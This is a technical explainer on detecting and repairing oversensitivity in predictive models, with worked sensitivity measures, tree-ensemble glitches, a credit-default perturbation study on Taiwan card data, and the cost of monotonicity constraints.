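# Managing model sensitivity: finding and fixing a predictive model's overreaction to small input changes before release

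## What oversensitivity is and how it is measured

A predictive model is a rule, usually fitted to past data, that turns the facts of a case into an estimate, such as a borrower's income and debts into a probability of default, or the pixels of a photograph into a label. Its sensitivity is how much the estimate changes when the facts change. Every useful model is sensitive to some degree, but a model is oversensitive where a small input change that should barely matter, given what people know about the thing predicted, changes the output a great deal. For example, two loan applicants whose incomes differ by a rounding error may get very different scores. Managing sensitivity means finding the inputs where this happens before the model goes into use, judging how much harm the overreaction could do, and then repairing the model or preventing its use on those inputs.

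Terminology varies by field. The international standard ISO/IEC *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) defines sensitivity as the extent to which a network's output varies when its inputs change, and stability as the extent to which the output stays the same. Both definitions are neutral. Calling a model oversensitive adds the judgement that its output varies too much, and making that judgement is harder than measuring the variation.

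### Perturbations and budgets

To measure sensitivity, a tester makes a small change to an input, called a perturbation, and observes the output. The perturbation budget is the largest change the test allows, in stated units, such as 5 per cent of a variable's standard deviation or one brightness level per pixel. A claim of stability is meaningless without a budget, because almost any model's output changes if the input changes enough. A later ISO/IEC draft includes this condition by defining stability as the ability to produce the same output under "specified perturbations".

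The changes that belong in the budget depend on the subject. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) use changes that should not alter the right answer, such as slight blur on a photograph, and grade each kind by strength. They also test combinations, because a lane detector may handle fog and motion blur separately but fail when both are present. If two perturbations acted independently, a model that is right on 90 per cent of images under one and 80 per cent under the other would be right on 72 per cent under both; a score far from 72 per cent shows that they interact. Three perturbations at six strengths each (counting "none" as a strength) already make 216 tests, so Arif and colleagues ran only the tests with one or two perturbations and trained a second model to predict the results of the others. The predictions were off by less than 7 per cent overall, and the method reduced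 the number of model runs by 60 to 80 per cent.

### Measuring the response near one input

Take a logistic model, the standard S-shaped curve for turning a score into a probability, with a single input x scaled to run from 0 to 1 and a weight of 8 on it:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(8x − 4.8)))

Adding 0.05 to x raises the model's output from 0.50 to about 0.60 at x = 0.60, but only from about 0.02 to about 0.03 at x = 0.114. The same change in input therefore has about ten times the effect at the first point. Sensitivity varies across the input space, so a single figure for overall sensitivity doesn't show a tester where the model overreacts.

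Local sensitivity, the output change per unit of input change near one particular input, has several formulas, which need not agree. The simplest is the gradient, the slope of the curve at the point itself:

f′(x) = 8 · f(x) · (1 − f(x))

That gives 2.0 at the first point and 0.16 at the second. With many inputs, the gradient is a list of such slopes, one partial derivative ∂f/∂xⱼ per input. Gradients take little compute, but *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) warns that they assume a nearly straight response around the chosen point and depend entirely on which point is chosen. A slope of zero can occur either at a minimum or where a rising curve briefly flattens, and the slope alone does not distinguish the two.

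A finite difference replaces the slope at a point with the average slope over a step of chosen size h:

(f(x + h) − f(x)) / h

With h = 0.05, the two values are 1.97 and 0.19. The second is larger than the gradient of 0.16 because the curve steepens over the step. A finite difference also reflects changes beyond the immediate neighbourhood because its step has a nonzero length. *Global Activity Scores* (2025) gives this as the reason for basing a sensitivity measure on finite differences instead of derivatives.

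The local Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on the ratio of output change to input change for every pair of points in a neighbourhood. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, define it for a ball of radius ε around x (‖·‖ stands for distance):

L(x, ε) = the largest value of ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ / ‖x₁ − x₂‖, over all distinct x₁ and x₂ within ε of x

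For ε = 0.05, the local Lipschitz constant is 2.0 at the first point and 0.23 at the second. A Lipschitz constant for the whole curve would be 2.0, which is a valid bound everywhere but overstates the steepness at the second point almost ninefold. Local constants are more useful for this reason, and *The robust way to stack and bag* (2022) reports that they track resistance to harmful perturbations better than the global constant does. The paper also notes that computing a neural network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as networks grow. Practitioners therefore use upper bounds, and *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) obtains tighter ones by using information about the input region.

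Asante and colleagues prove that a finite-difference ratio taken inside the ball never exceeds the local Lipschitz constant. A high ratio therefore proves that the region is steep, but a low ratio doesn't rule this out, because the tester may have changed the input in a direction that barely affects the output. They also show that a classifier can be right about a case by any margin and still have an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant around it, so confidence in a prediction is not evidence that the prediction is stable.

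The last two measures drop the ratio and report the output change itself, for a stated budget. The average response is the expected change under a random perturbation δ:

A(x) = E |f(x + δ) − f(x)|, with δ drawn from a stated distribution

*Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) defines local sensitivity in just this way, adding up the changes in the probabilities of all the classes. The worst response is the largest change that any permitted perturbation can cause:

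W(x) = the largest value of |f(x + δ) − f(x)|, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

It can never exceed ε times the local Lipschitz constant, so a bound on the constant is also a bound on the damage.

All these figures depend on the scale of the output, so sensitivity should be measured on the scale the decision uses. The logistic model's log-odds, the quantity inside the exponential, change by 8 per unit of x everywhere, and the step of 0.05 multiplies the odds by about 1.5 at both points. A lender that prices loans in proportion to default risk would care more about the move from 0.02 to 0.03, an increase of nearly half, than about the move from 0.50 to 0.60.

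A decision tree, by contrast, sorts a case by a series of yes-or-no questions ("is x below 0.40?") and gives the same output to every case with the same answers. Suppose the output is 0.12 below the threshold of 0.40 and 0.31 above it. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it does not exist, so a gradient check would pass this tree as stable. Only a perturbation of finite size that crosses the threshold reveals the jump of 0.19. The ratio of output change to input change grows as that perturbation shrinks, from 3.8 for a step of 0.05 to 190 for a step of 0.001, so the tree has no finite Lipschitz constant on any region that contains the threshold.

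The table compares the measures when the input can change by up to 0.05 in either direction. The finite difference uses a step of +0.05, and the average response weights all permitted changes equally.

| Measure | Logistic, output 0.50 | Logistic, output 0.02 | Tree, 0.01 below threshold | Tree, 0.04 below threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Finite difference | 1.97 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
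| Local Lipschitz constant | 2.0 | 0.23 | none (unbounded) | none (unbounded) |
| Average response | 0.050 | 0.004 | 0.076 | 0.019 |
| Worst response | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

### Average-case and worst-case tests

The first and last columns rank the two models differently. The logistic model at 0.50 is more than twice as sensitive by average response as the tree 0.04 below its threshold, but less sensitive by worst response. Both figures are correct, because nine in ten random perturbations leave the tree's output unchanged and the rest change it by 0.19.

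An average-case test summarises the model's response to many random perturbations, while a worst-case test searches for the most damaging perturbation within the budget. Because a classifier outputs a label, it either meets the worst-case requirement at an input x or fails it. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) states this requirement as a property to prove: no input within distance ε of x receives a different label. If the property fails, there is an adversarial example near x, which is an input altered slightly, by deliberate search, so that the model gets it wrong.

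A worst-case test fails an input if the model mislabels any nearby input, so it doesn't show how many nearby inputs are mislabelled. In *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) give the example of two correctly labelled photographs that both fail this test, although 99 per cent of the inputs near the first keep the right label and only 1 per cent of those near the second do. They instead measure the probability that the label stays the same under random noise, which a tester can estimate by drawing many noisy copies and counting. This is slow, since the estimate needed about 10,000 copies per photograph to stabilise for the small image networks they studied. They therefore derived formulas that approximate the probability from the model's gradients, and these work best where the model is close to linear.

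An average over random changes can also miss an overreaction, and the risk grows with the number of inputs. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained networks to tell apart pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. A directed search found a tiny change that fooled the typical network on about 90 per cent of test images. They then gave each vulnerable image 2,000 random perturbations of up to twice the size of the smallest successful attack, and only 0.17 per cent of those images were misclassified even once. The share rose to 2.6 per cent at five times the size and 41 per cent at ten times. The networks are old and small by present standards, but the reason is geometric. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a random change is spread over all of them, so only about one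 part in 55 of its length points in any given direction, including the one that leads to the error. Sutton and colleagues prove that where the boundary between two labels is locally flat, the chance of crossing it at random shrinks exponentially as the number of inputs grows.

Random testing is a fair way to find out whether any damaging perturbation exists for a model with a dozen inputs, but a poor one for a model with thousands. Often the concern is instead how the model responds to random changes. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) observes that most research on robustness addresses worst cases, and *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark for robustness to random changes, partly because researchers had been measuring it in ways that could not be compared. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*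 (2022) argues that resistance to deliberate attack does not necessarily indicate resistance to accidental errors. That seems right, since the errors of a faulty thermometer, for example, are not chosen to do the most harm. The worst case matters most where an adversary supplies the inputs or a single failure is intolerable. For ordinary measurement noise, the average is a better guide to what users will meet, provided the tester also looks at the tail of the results.

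### When a steep response is right

A model must respond sharply where the true outcome changes sharply. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, give the example of a university that admits only students above a cut-off grade. Two applicants with almost identical grades on either side of the cut-off face different outcomes, and a model that removed this difference would be wrong about both. Reducing a model's sensitivity everywhere replaces oversensitivity with undersensitivity, where the output stays the same even though the input has changed in a way that matters. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that defences against oversensitivity can worsen undersensitivity.

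A sharp response to a small input change is sometimes legitimate. Chandra and colleagues checked a published classifier made of decision trees in the regions around 2,200 test cases and found 258 places where a small perturbation changed the predicted label. They then compared the labels of training cases in the same small neighbourhood. In 35 places those labels also differed, which gave some justification for the changed prediction. In 137 they all agreed, which suggests oversensitivity. The other 86 had too few training cases nearby to tell. Where there was enough data to judge, about a fifth of the changes were therefore defensible. The check assumes that the training labels are correct, and in the third of places where it was inconclusive, a tester would need knowledge from outside the data set.

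One kind of oversensitivity can be recognized with less outside knowledge. Chandra and colleagues use the term "glitch" for cases where the output reverses twice as one input rises through a narrow range. For example, a model might reject applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accept one with 8.65, which no sensible admissions rule would do. The researchers found a similar reversal in a tree-based model of breast cancer risk that they had trained on public data. The predicted likelihood of malignancy dropped and recovered within a tiny range of a measurement for which higher values normally indicate greater danger. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

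The tree with outputs of 0.12 and 0.31 has a single step and no glitch, so its shape alone doesn't show whether it is oversensitive. The jump may be accurate if 0.40 is a legal limit that changes what happens to a borrower. But if x is a debt ratio and nothing real changes at 0.40, the output should change gradually, and the tree is oversensitive there.

### Neighbouring questions

A model can be unstable in ways that perturbing an input will not reveal, such as being sensitive to its training sample. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) describes how a small change in the training data can reorder the first questions of a decision tree and change everything below them. Testers study this sensitivity by refitting the model on altered data and comparing the versions, whereas a perturbation test keeps the fitted model fixed and changes only the input.

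A shift in the population is different again. If a recession moves many borrowers from the flat lower end of the logistic curve to its steep middle, the curve and its local sensitivity at each point stay the same, but far more borrowers are now where a small error in x matters. A test result from last year's applicants can therefore go out of date even if the model doesn't change. The distinction between sensitivity and population shift is not perfectly sharp because, as Han and colleagues point out, adding random noise to every input is itself a mild shift in the data.

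Then there is global sensitivity analysis, an older and larger field that shares the name. It apportions the variance of a model's output among its inputs across the whole input space. Its best-known tool is the Sobol index, which in its first-order form is

Sᵢ = Var(E(Y | Xᵢ)) / Var(Y)

The first-order index for an input Xᵢ is the share of the output Y's total variance that remains when Y is averaged over all the other inputs and only Xᵢ varies. A total index adds the effects that Xᵢ has jointly with other inputs. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, applied the method to a model of the strength of metals with ten uncertain inputs. One input explained about 70 per cent of the variance on its own, two others about 10 and 5 per cent, and one pair acting jointly a further 6 per cent. Someone who wanted to reduce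 the model's uncertainty would therefore start by measuring the first of these inputs more accurately.

The same index does not measure local steepness. In the one-input logistic model, the Sobol index of x is 1 because x accounts for all the variance, and it would still be 1 if the weight were 0.8 instead of 8. Averaging over the whole space also hides differences between regions. Kozlova, Helo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Global Importance*, built a test function, Y = X₁ + (1 + 4X₂)·X₃, in which X₂ is either 0 or 1. X₁ and X₃ matter equally when X₂ is 0, but X₃ accounts for about 96 per cent of the variance when X₂ is 1. They propose an index, running from 0 to 1, of how much the ranking changes from region to region. If one input carries 80 per cent of the importance in one region and 20 per cent in the other, and a second input does the reverse, the index is 0.6. *Overcoming global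 sensitivity limitations* (2025) also warns that relying too much on global measures leads to poor results in later analysis. Global indices are still useful as a quick guide to which inputs to perturb first.

### Four steps from test to release

Developers work on a model's oversensitivity in four steps, but they often return to an earlier step when a late one fails.

The first step is to find the regions where a permitted input change moves the output too far. The choice between random sampling, directed search and mathematical proof depends on the number of inputs and the form of the model. Tree models allow an exhaustive count because their thresholds divide the input space into a finite number of regions, each with a constant output. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) call a region sensitive if changing only the chosen inputs, by no more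 than a set number of thresholds, can shift the output by more than a set gap. Their example has two trees and two inputs with two thresholds each, which makes nine regions. In two of these regions, crossing a single threshold of the first input moves the output between −15 and 70, a difference of 85, which exceeds the permitted gap of 80.

Next, the testers check how many real cases fall in each region they found, because a count of regions gives an empty region the same weight as one that holds thousands of applicants. They also check whether the true risk also changes quickly there, and whether the jumps in prediction change any decisions. If a lender refuses applicants above a predicted risk of 0.20, the tree's jump from 0.12 to 0.31 is a decision flip, because it moves a case across the cut-off and changes the outcome. With a cut-off of 0.50, the same jump changes no decision. How to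 grade severity is part of the release decision.

Remediation is any change to the model, its inputs or its permitted use that reduces the harm. A common form is regularisation, in which developers add a penalty to the training objective that favours a simpler or smoother model over one that follows every quirk of the data. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) notes that the usual penalties on the size of a network's weights also hold down its Lipschitz constant. Naik and colleagues found that tree models trained on census data with stronger penalties had fewer sensitive regions, with negligible loss of predictive performance. Image classifiers often need stronger measures, such as adversarial training and smoothing. Some repairs don't change the model. Developers can measure x more precisely, which shrinks the perturbations that occur in practice, or send every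 case near a threshold to a person.

The decision on release follows a new round of tests, because repairing one region can make another oversensitive. The decision is easier if the limit is fixed in advance. Naik and colleagues imagine a regulator that lets a credit model be sensitive on at most 1 per cent of its input space. Their method estimates this share to within a chosen margin of error, at a chosen level of confidence, so a lender can reject a model whose estimate exceeds the limit even after allowing for the margin. If the limit falls within the margin, the lender has to make a more precise estimate or treat the model as having failed.

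## Credit-default models: finding unstable regions by random perturbation

A credit-default model estimates the probability that a borrower will fail to repay. It usually has a few dozen inputs, mostly sums of money and records of late payment. This is few enough for random perturbation, and because each input has a plain meaning, a tester can judge whether changing it should affect the estimate. The method in this section comes from the model risk staff of Wells Fargo, an American bank, who check models built by other departments, as bank supervisors expect. *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations* (Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and a trial on public data about credit-card customers in Taiwan.

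The data cover 30,000 customers from April to September 2005, about 22 per cent of whom defaulted. Each record has 23 inputs: the credit limit, age, sex, education, marital status and, for each of the six months, the repayment status (how far behind the customer was), the bill amount and the amount paid. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, a neural network and a boosted-tree model built with XGBoost. A boosted-tree model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the trees before it.

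The researchers compared the models' accuracy by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen customer who repaid. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. On customers held back from training, the logistic regression scored 0.745, the neural network 0.765 and the boosted trees 0.778. The boosted trees also had the largest gap between training and test AUC, at 0.035, against 0.027 for the network and 0.008 for the logistic regression. A large gap suggests that a model has learned chance patterns in its training data, and the researchers wanted to know whether this had made the boosted trees unstable.

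### Perturbing a customer's record

The test makes 100 slightly altered copies of each customer in the test set. For a numeric input j, each copy adds

Δxⱼ = εⱼ · b · σⱼ

where σⱼ is the input's standard deviation, b is the budget and εⱼ is a random draw from the bell-shaped normal distribution. In the main test b was 5 per cent. This budget sets the typical size of a change and not a hard limit, since about a third of the draws exceed it and one in twenty is more than twice as large. If a change takes a value outside the range seen in the data, the researchers move it back to the nearest end of the range.

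The random draws for different inputs are correlated in the same way as the inputs. A customer's bills in successive months tend to be similar, so the perturbation raises or lowers them together. Independent noise would produce records that no real customer has, and a model's behaviour on those matters little.

A fixed share of the standard deviation can still be a large change for some customers. Suppose a bill variable has a standard deviation of 70,000 New Taiwan dollars because a few customers owe a great deal. The typical change at 5 per cent is then 3,500 dollars, which is more than the whole bill of someone who owes 3,000. Prakash R and colleagues therefore also use an adaptive version with smaller noise where the data are dense. They sort customers into bins by the size of the input, measure the spread s within each bin, smooth it across neighbouring bins, and replace σⱼ with

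σⱼ · s / min(largest s, σⱼ)

If the spread is 2,000 dollars among customers with small bills and above 70,000 dollars in the widest bin, this scale is 2,000 dollars and the typical change falls to 100 dollars. The researchers call the version with the same noise for everyone "raw".

The test rounds altered values of whole-number inputs, such as age and repayment status, to the nearest whole number. Noise below 0.5 therefore has no effect, so the researchers increased the noise on these inputs until some values changed.

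Categories have no natural distance, so the researchers take the difference between two groups' average default rates and divide it by the largest such difference for that input. The default rate was 19.7 per cent among customers with a graduate degree, 23.5 per cent with a university education, 25.6 per cent with a high-school education and 7.7 per cent in the category "others". The distance from university to high school is 0.12, while the distance from high school to "others" is 1. The researchers add the distances for the three categorical inputs, and the total may not exceed three times the budget. The altered combination must also occur in the training data.

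The 20 per cent budget used in the main test allows a total distance of 0.6. A change of sex always has a distance of 1, and a change from married to single has a distance of 0.97, so the test can only move customers among the three named levels of education and between "married" and "others". The distance also depends on the outcome the model predicts, so two groups that default equally often count as neighbours even if they differ in every other respect. Prakash R and colleagues acknowledge that expert knowledge might give a more accurate measure of closeness.

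### From 100 predictions to one number

The response for one customer is the root-mean-square change in the prediction f over the K = 100 altered copies:

rPPV(x) = √( (1/K) · Σₖ (f(x + Δxₖ) − f(x))² )

rPPV stands for "root perturbed prediction volatility", and ArPPV is its average over all customers. Suppose the predictions for four perturbed copies of a customer's data differ from the original prediction by 0, 0.01, −0.01 and 0.10. The mean absolute change is 0.03, but the rPPV is about 0.05 because squaring gives the one large change more weight. rPPV compares each new prediction with the model's original prediction, not the true outcome, so it measures instability separately from ordinary error.

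The table gives the ArPPV for a 5 per cent budget when only the numeric inputs change.

| Model | Raw, correlated | Raw, independent | Adaptive, correlated | Adaptive, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.422 | 0.378 | 0.118 | 0.107 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.456 | 0.159 | 0.152 |
| Neural network | 0.499 | 0.426 | 0.149 | 0.139 |

The models rank in the same order in every column. Correlated noise has more effect than independent noise because it moves all six bills in the same direction, whereas independent changes partly cancel. Adaptive noise reduces every figure to about a third of its raw value or less, so much of the raw volatility comes from changes that are large for the customers concerned.

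The unit of these figures is unclear. Prakash R and colleagues define f as a predicted probability when the outcome is yes or no, but then noise of a twentieth of a standard deviation would typically change a prediction by 0.42, enough to move a customer from a 20 per cent risk to 62 per cent. Log-odds are a better guess, and the logistic regression allows a check. Its log-odds are a weighted sum of the inputs, and the correlated noise has the same pattern of variation as the data at 5 per cent of the size, so the change in log-odds should be about 5 per cent of their standard deviation across customers. A change of 0.42 implies a standard deviation of about 8.4, so an increase of one standard deviation would multiply the odds of default by more than 4,000. A model with such extreme predictions and an AUC of 0.745 would give many customers a near-certain prediction that turned out to be wrong.

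The most likely explanation is that the figures are in log-odds and that most of the change comes from the enlarged noise on whole-number inputs, particularly repayment status. Either way, the figures are reliable only for ranking the models. The researchers also recommend using ArPPV for ranking, because it has no natural upper limit.

A lender that states the unit can set a limit in advance. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports on a credit-risk model, built by combining several others, that exceeded its developers' limit. They perturbed the inputs ten times at a strength of 1 per cent and allowed an average change in predicted probability of up to 0.05. The average was 0.078 and the largest change was 0.33. Borrowers supply this model's inputs themselves, so errors of 1 per cent must be common.

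### Locating the unstable regions

To find where the instability lies, Prakash R and colleagues looked more closely at the boosted trees, perturbing the numeric inputs with a budget of 2 per cent. They took the tenth of customers with the highest rPPV and asked how these differ from the rest. Their measure was the population stability index, which banks ordinarily use to check whether this year's applicants resemble last year's. It divides an input into bins and adds up

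(wᵢ − rᵢ) · ln(wᵢ / rᵢ)

where wᵢ is the share of the worst tenth that falls in bin i and rᵢ is the share of the other customers. The index is zero if the two groups have the same distribution, and grows as they diverge.

For the boosted trees under raw noise, the latest bill (BILL_AMT1 in the data set) had an index of 1.51, compared with 0.21 for the credit limit and 0.03 for age. The unstable customers therefore differ from the others mainly in what they owe and pay, and hardly at all in age.

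Rare categories can make the index infinite, as happened with several of the repayment-status inputs. In the worked example for one of them, 88 per cent of the worst tenth were in the category coded 0, compared with 51 per cent of the rest. That difference is real, but the index was infinite because one rare category contained 0.02 per cent of the other customers and none of the worst tenth, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The published shares imply that the worst tenth had 600 members, so the rare category contained a single person. Without that category, the index would be about 0.85. Merging rare categories before calculating the index avoids the problem.

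The other way to locate the regions is to fit a small decision tree, separate from the model under test, that predicts rPPV from the inputs. The tree splits customers where doing so best separates stable predictions from unstable ones, so each of its end points describes a region in plain terms, such as a bill below one amount and a payment above another. Unlike the index, which considers one input at a time, the tree can find regions that depend on two or three inputs together.

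Both tools ranked BILL_AMT1 as the main source of volatility under raw noise. Under adaptive noise, the most recent repayment status ranked first and an earlier month's bill second, and the trees also split on some of the payment amounts. The bills are so strongly correlated that one may appear only because it stands in for another. A high index also does not prove that the boosted trees are faulty, because the index for BILL_AMT1 was even higher, at 2.01, for the logistic regression, which cannot be jagged.

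The researchers therefore perturbed one input at a time, holding everything else fixed, to separate the effects of correlated inputs. They compared all three models, using the other two as a control for the boosted trees. BILL_AMT1 again caused high volatility in the boosted trees, much more than in the other models. The monthly payment amounts, especially PAY_AMT2, also caused extra volatility specific to the boosted trees. The researchers then examined BILL_AMT1 and PAY_AMT2 more closely.

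### Steep or jagged

Prakash R and colleagues use two checks to tell whether a high rPPV comes from a justified steep response or from a jagged one.

The partial dependence plot shows the average prediction as one input varies. To draw it, a tester sets the input to the same value v for every customer, leaves their other inputs alone, averages the predictions, and repeats this for each v along the range:

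PD(v) = (1/n) · Σᵢ f(v, other inputs of customer i)

If customers have a high rPPV where this curve is steep, and the steepness makes sense to someone who knows lending, the model is working as intended. The plot can hide reversals, because those in opposite directions for different customers cancel in the average. When inputs are correlated, it also relies on some impossible records, such as a huge bill in one month for someone who owes almost nothing in the others.

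The second check counts monotonicity violations, places where the prediction changes direction as the input rises through a customer's small neighbourhood. Over that short distance, a sound model's prediction should only rise, only fall or stay flat, so the researchers expect at most one violation. They define the count through changes in the curve's second derivative, which, taken literally, could penalise a smooth S-curve that never reverses, so counting reversals is the better reading. A high rPPV points to steepness if there are no violations and to jaggedness if there are many.

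For BILL_AMT1, the boosted trees had a jagged curve and a number of violations. The neural network's curve had the same broad shape but few or no violations. Since the network was almost as accurate, the broad shape probably reflects real risk, while the jaggedness is an artifact of the trees. For PAY_AMT2, the boosted trees' curve had one sharp transition, and customers with an rPPV above 0.1 also had many violations under raw noise. Most of these violations disappeared under adaptive noise, but customers with small payments still had a higher rPPV than in the other models. Therefore, some but not all of the trees' response to PAY_AMT2 may be legitimate.

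Boosted trees are prone to this fault because different trees can have slightly different thresholds for the same input. As the input rises, one tree may add to the predicted risk just before another subtracts from it. Chandra and colleagues call this kind of reversal a "glitch" and prove that it always needs thresholds from two different trees. They measure its size as the smaller of the two jumps divided by the width of the input interval. If the predicted risk goes from 0.20 to 0.12 and back to 0.19 while a scaled input rises by 0.01, the size is 0.07 / 0.01 = 7.

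Their search for glitches is exhaustive, whereas Wells Fargo's samples at random. They translate the trees into equations and inequalities and give these to an optimisation program, which looks for the worst glitch anywhere in the input space. The problem is NP-complete even for trees four questions deep, but for most of the published models they tried, with up to 1,000 trees, the program finished within about an hour and a half. It found glitches in almost all of them. The gradient searches that suit neural networks don't work here because a tree ensemble has no useful gradient.

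Chandra and colleagues suspect that most glitches arise where training data are scarce, though they haven't tested this. The Taiwan results suggest that scarcity isn't the only cause. Most customers have small bills, so data are plentiful in that range, yet the boosted trees remained more volatile there than the other models, even under the reduced adaptive noise.

### Why Wells Fargo's staff still preferred the boosted trees

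The ranking of the models depends on which inputs the test changes and by how much.

| Inputs perturbed | Most stable | Middle | Least stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric only, 5% (raw) | Logistic regression | Neural network | Boosted trees |
| Categorical only | Boosted trees | Logistic regression | Neural network |
| Both, 5% numeric and 20% categorical (raw) | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Neural network |
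| Both, larger budgets | Boosted trees | Logistic regression | Neural network |

The neural network relied more on sex, education and marital status than the other two models did, so changes to these inputs affected it most. Its volatility under numeric noise also rose faster as the budget grew. It was less volatile than the boosted trees at budgets below 5 per cent, and the two were close at 5 per cent.

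Prakash R and colleagues preferred the boosted trees to the logistic regression and the network. The trees had the best AUC on unseen customers and on the perturbed data, where their scores also varied least from one set of perturbations to the next. The logistic regression was steadier, but its AUC was 0.033 lower. The network was less accurate than the trees and more fragile when perturbations could change categories.

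The choice is reasonable, although the stability argument for it is weaker than the accuracy argument. The researchers insist that robustness tests should use small budgets, and the boosted trees were the least stable model under small numeric changes. They do better in the combined test because their predictions stay steady when a customer's education or marital status changes, but errors in those fields are less common than slightly wrong amounts of money. The numeric difference is modest, though. In the first column of the ArPPV table, the boosted trees are 23 per cent more volatile than the logistic regression and only 4 per cent more volatile than the network. A lender would also want to know how many customers cross its approval threshold under these perturbations, which can't be determined from an average change in the prediction.

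### Monotonicity constraints and their cost

The researchers suggest that monotonicity constraints might make the boosted trees more stable. Such a constraint allows the prediction to move in only one direction as an input rises, so that more missed payments, for example, can never lower the predicted risk. Chandra's group notes that a model that is monotonic in every input has no glitches.

XGBoost enforces a monotonic constraint while it builds each tree. If predicted risk must rise with an input, it rejects any split on that input that would predict lower risk for higher values. It also limits the values further down both branches so that later splits cannot reverse the order. Each tree's output then rises with the input or stays flat, and so does the sum of the trees. The constraint works only for inputs with a meaningful order, and it doesn't limit how steeply the prediction changes.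 A tree that jumps from 0.12 to 0.31 at a threshold still satisfies it.

In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) measured the accuracy lost to monotonicity constraints on five public data sets, including the Taiwan one. He fitted each model with and without the constraints on the same training data, chose the settings by the same procedure, and reported the percentage of AUC lost. As a check, he also fitted models with every constraint reversed. The table gives his results for XGBoost.

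| Data set | Training cases | Inputs constrained | AUC lost, right direction | AUC lost, wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.3% | about 3.7% |
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 1.1% (may be zero) | 2.5% (may be zero) |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 9.7% |

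The loss in AUC was small where data were plentiful and largest for the Polish companies, where he constrained almost two thirds of the inputs. There the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, also worsened by about 13 per cent, so a lender that prices loans from the probabilities would lose more than the AUC suggests. A constraint in the wrong direction greatly reduces performance because it largely prevents the model from using the input. The last column therefore roughly measures how much the constrained inputs contribute to performance.

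For the Taiwan data, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the loss is 0.3 to 1.3 per cent. A loss of 0.8 per cent would lower the AUC of Wells Fargo's boosted trees from 0.778 to about 0.772, still above the neural network's 0.765. In Koklev's plot of predictions against the most recent repayment status, the constraint removed several dips that made no economic sense.

However, Koklev's figure does not measure the loss from the repair Wells Fargo's staff had in mind. He constrained the credit limit, education, marital status and the six repayment-status inputs, but none of the bill or payment amounts, and the jaggedness was in two of those, BILL_AMT1 and PAY_AMT2. A constraint on payments is easy to defend, because paying more should not make a customer riskier. The direction for bills is less obvious, since a large bill may belong to someone in difficulty or to a prosperous customer with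 a high limit. If lending experts can't agree on a direction, it is better to leave the input unconstrained, as Koklev also advises.

Evidence in the Wells Fargo paper casts doubt on two of his nine constraints. He required risk to rise through the education codes, which end with "others", but that group defaulted least of all. He also required it to rise from married to single, although single customers defaulted slightly less often than married ones. These are average rates, and the relationship may differ once the other inputs are held fixed. Still, some of the 0.8 per cent may come from constraining an input in the wrong direction. Neither study fitted a constrained model and then repeated the perturbation test, so the improvement in ArPPV is also unknown.

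Stronger regularisation is an alternative that needs no decision about direction. Naik and colleagues compared four strengths of penalty in models of census data, across 78 combinations of tree depth, number of trees and chosen input, and found that stronger regularisation reduced the number of sensitive regions. Given half an hour per problem, their counting method finished 1,552 of 3,194 test problems, and fewer than half of those in which the model had more than 400 thresholds. Random perturbation is not limited by model size in this way, and it may be the only practical way to check that a repair to a large model has worked.

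### Errors in training data and newer tabular models

Maurino (2026), in *Measuring the Sensitivity of Classification Models with the Error Sensitivity Profile*, put errors into the training data instead of a customer's record, then tested the refitted models on clean cases. He used 14 kinds of classifier, including logistic regression, a neural network and XGBoost, and records of 12,330 online shopping sessions and 1,000 German borrowers. He corrupted up to 80 per cent of the values in an input or group of inputs, in steps of 20 per cent, for example with noise or outliers. He also tried wrong labels and duplicated records. He repeated each experiment 30 times.

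The profile consists of the correlation between the amount of error and the loss of performance, the average change in performance over the whole range of error levels as a share of performance on clean data, and the slope of each stretch over which performance only rises or only falls. Maurino counted a combination of classifier, error type and input as important if the effect was statistically significant and the average change exceeded 5 per cent. Only 44 of 728 combinations met both criteria for the shopping data, and 77 of 980 for the credit data.

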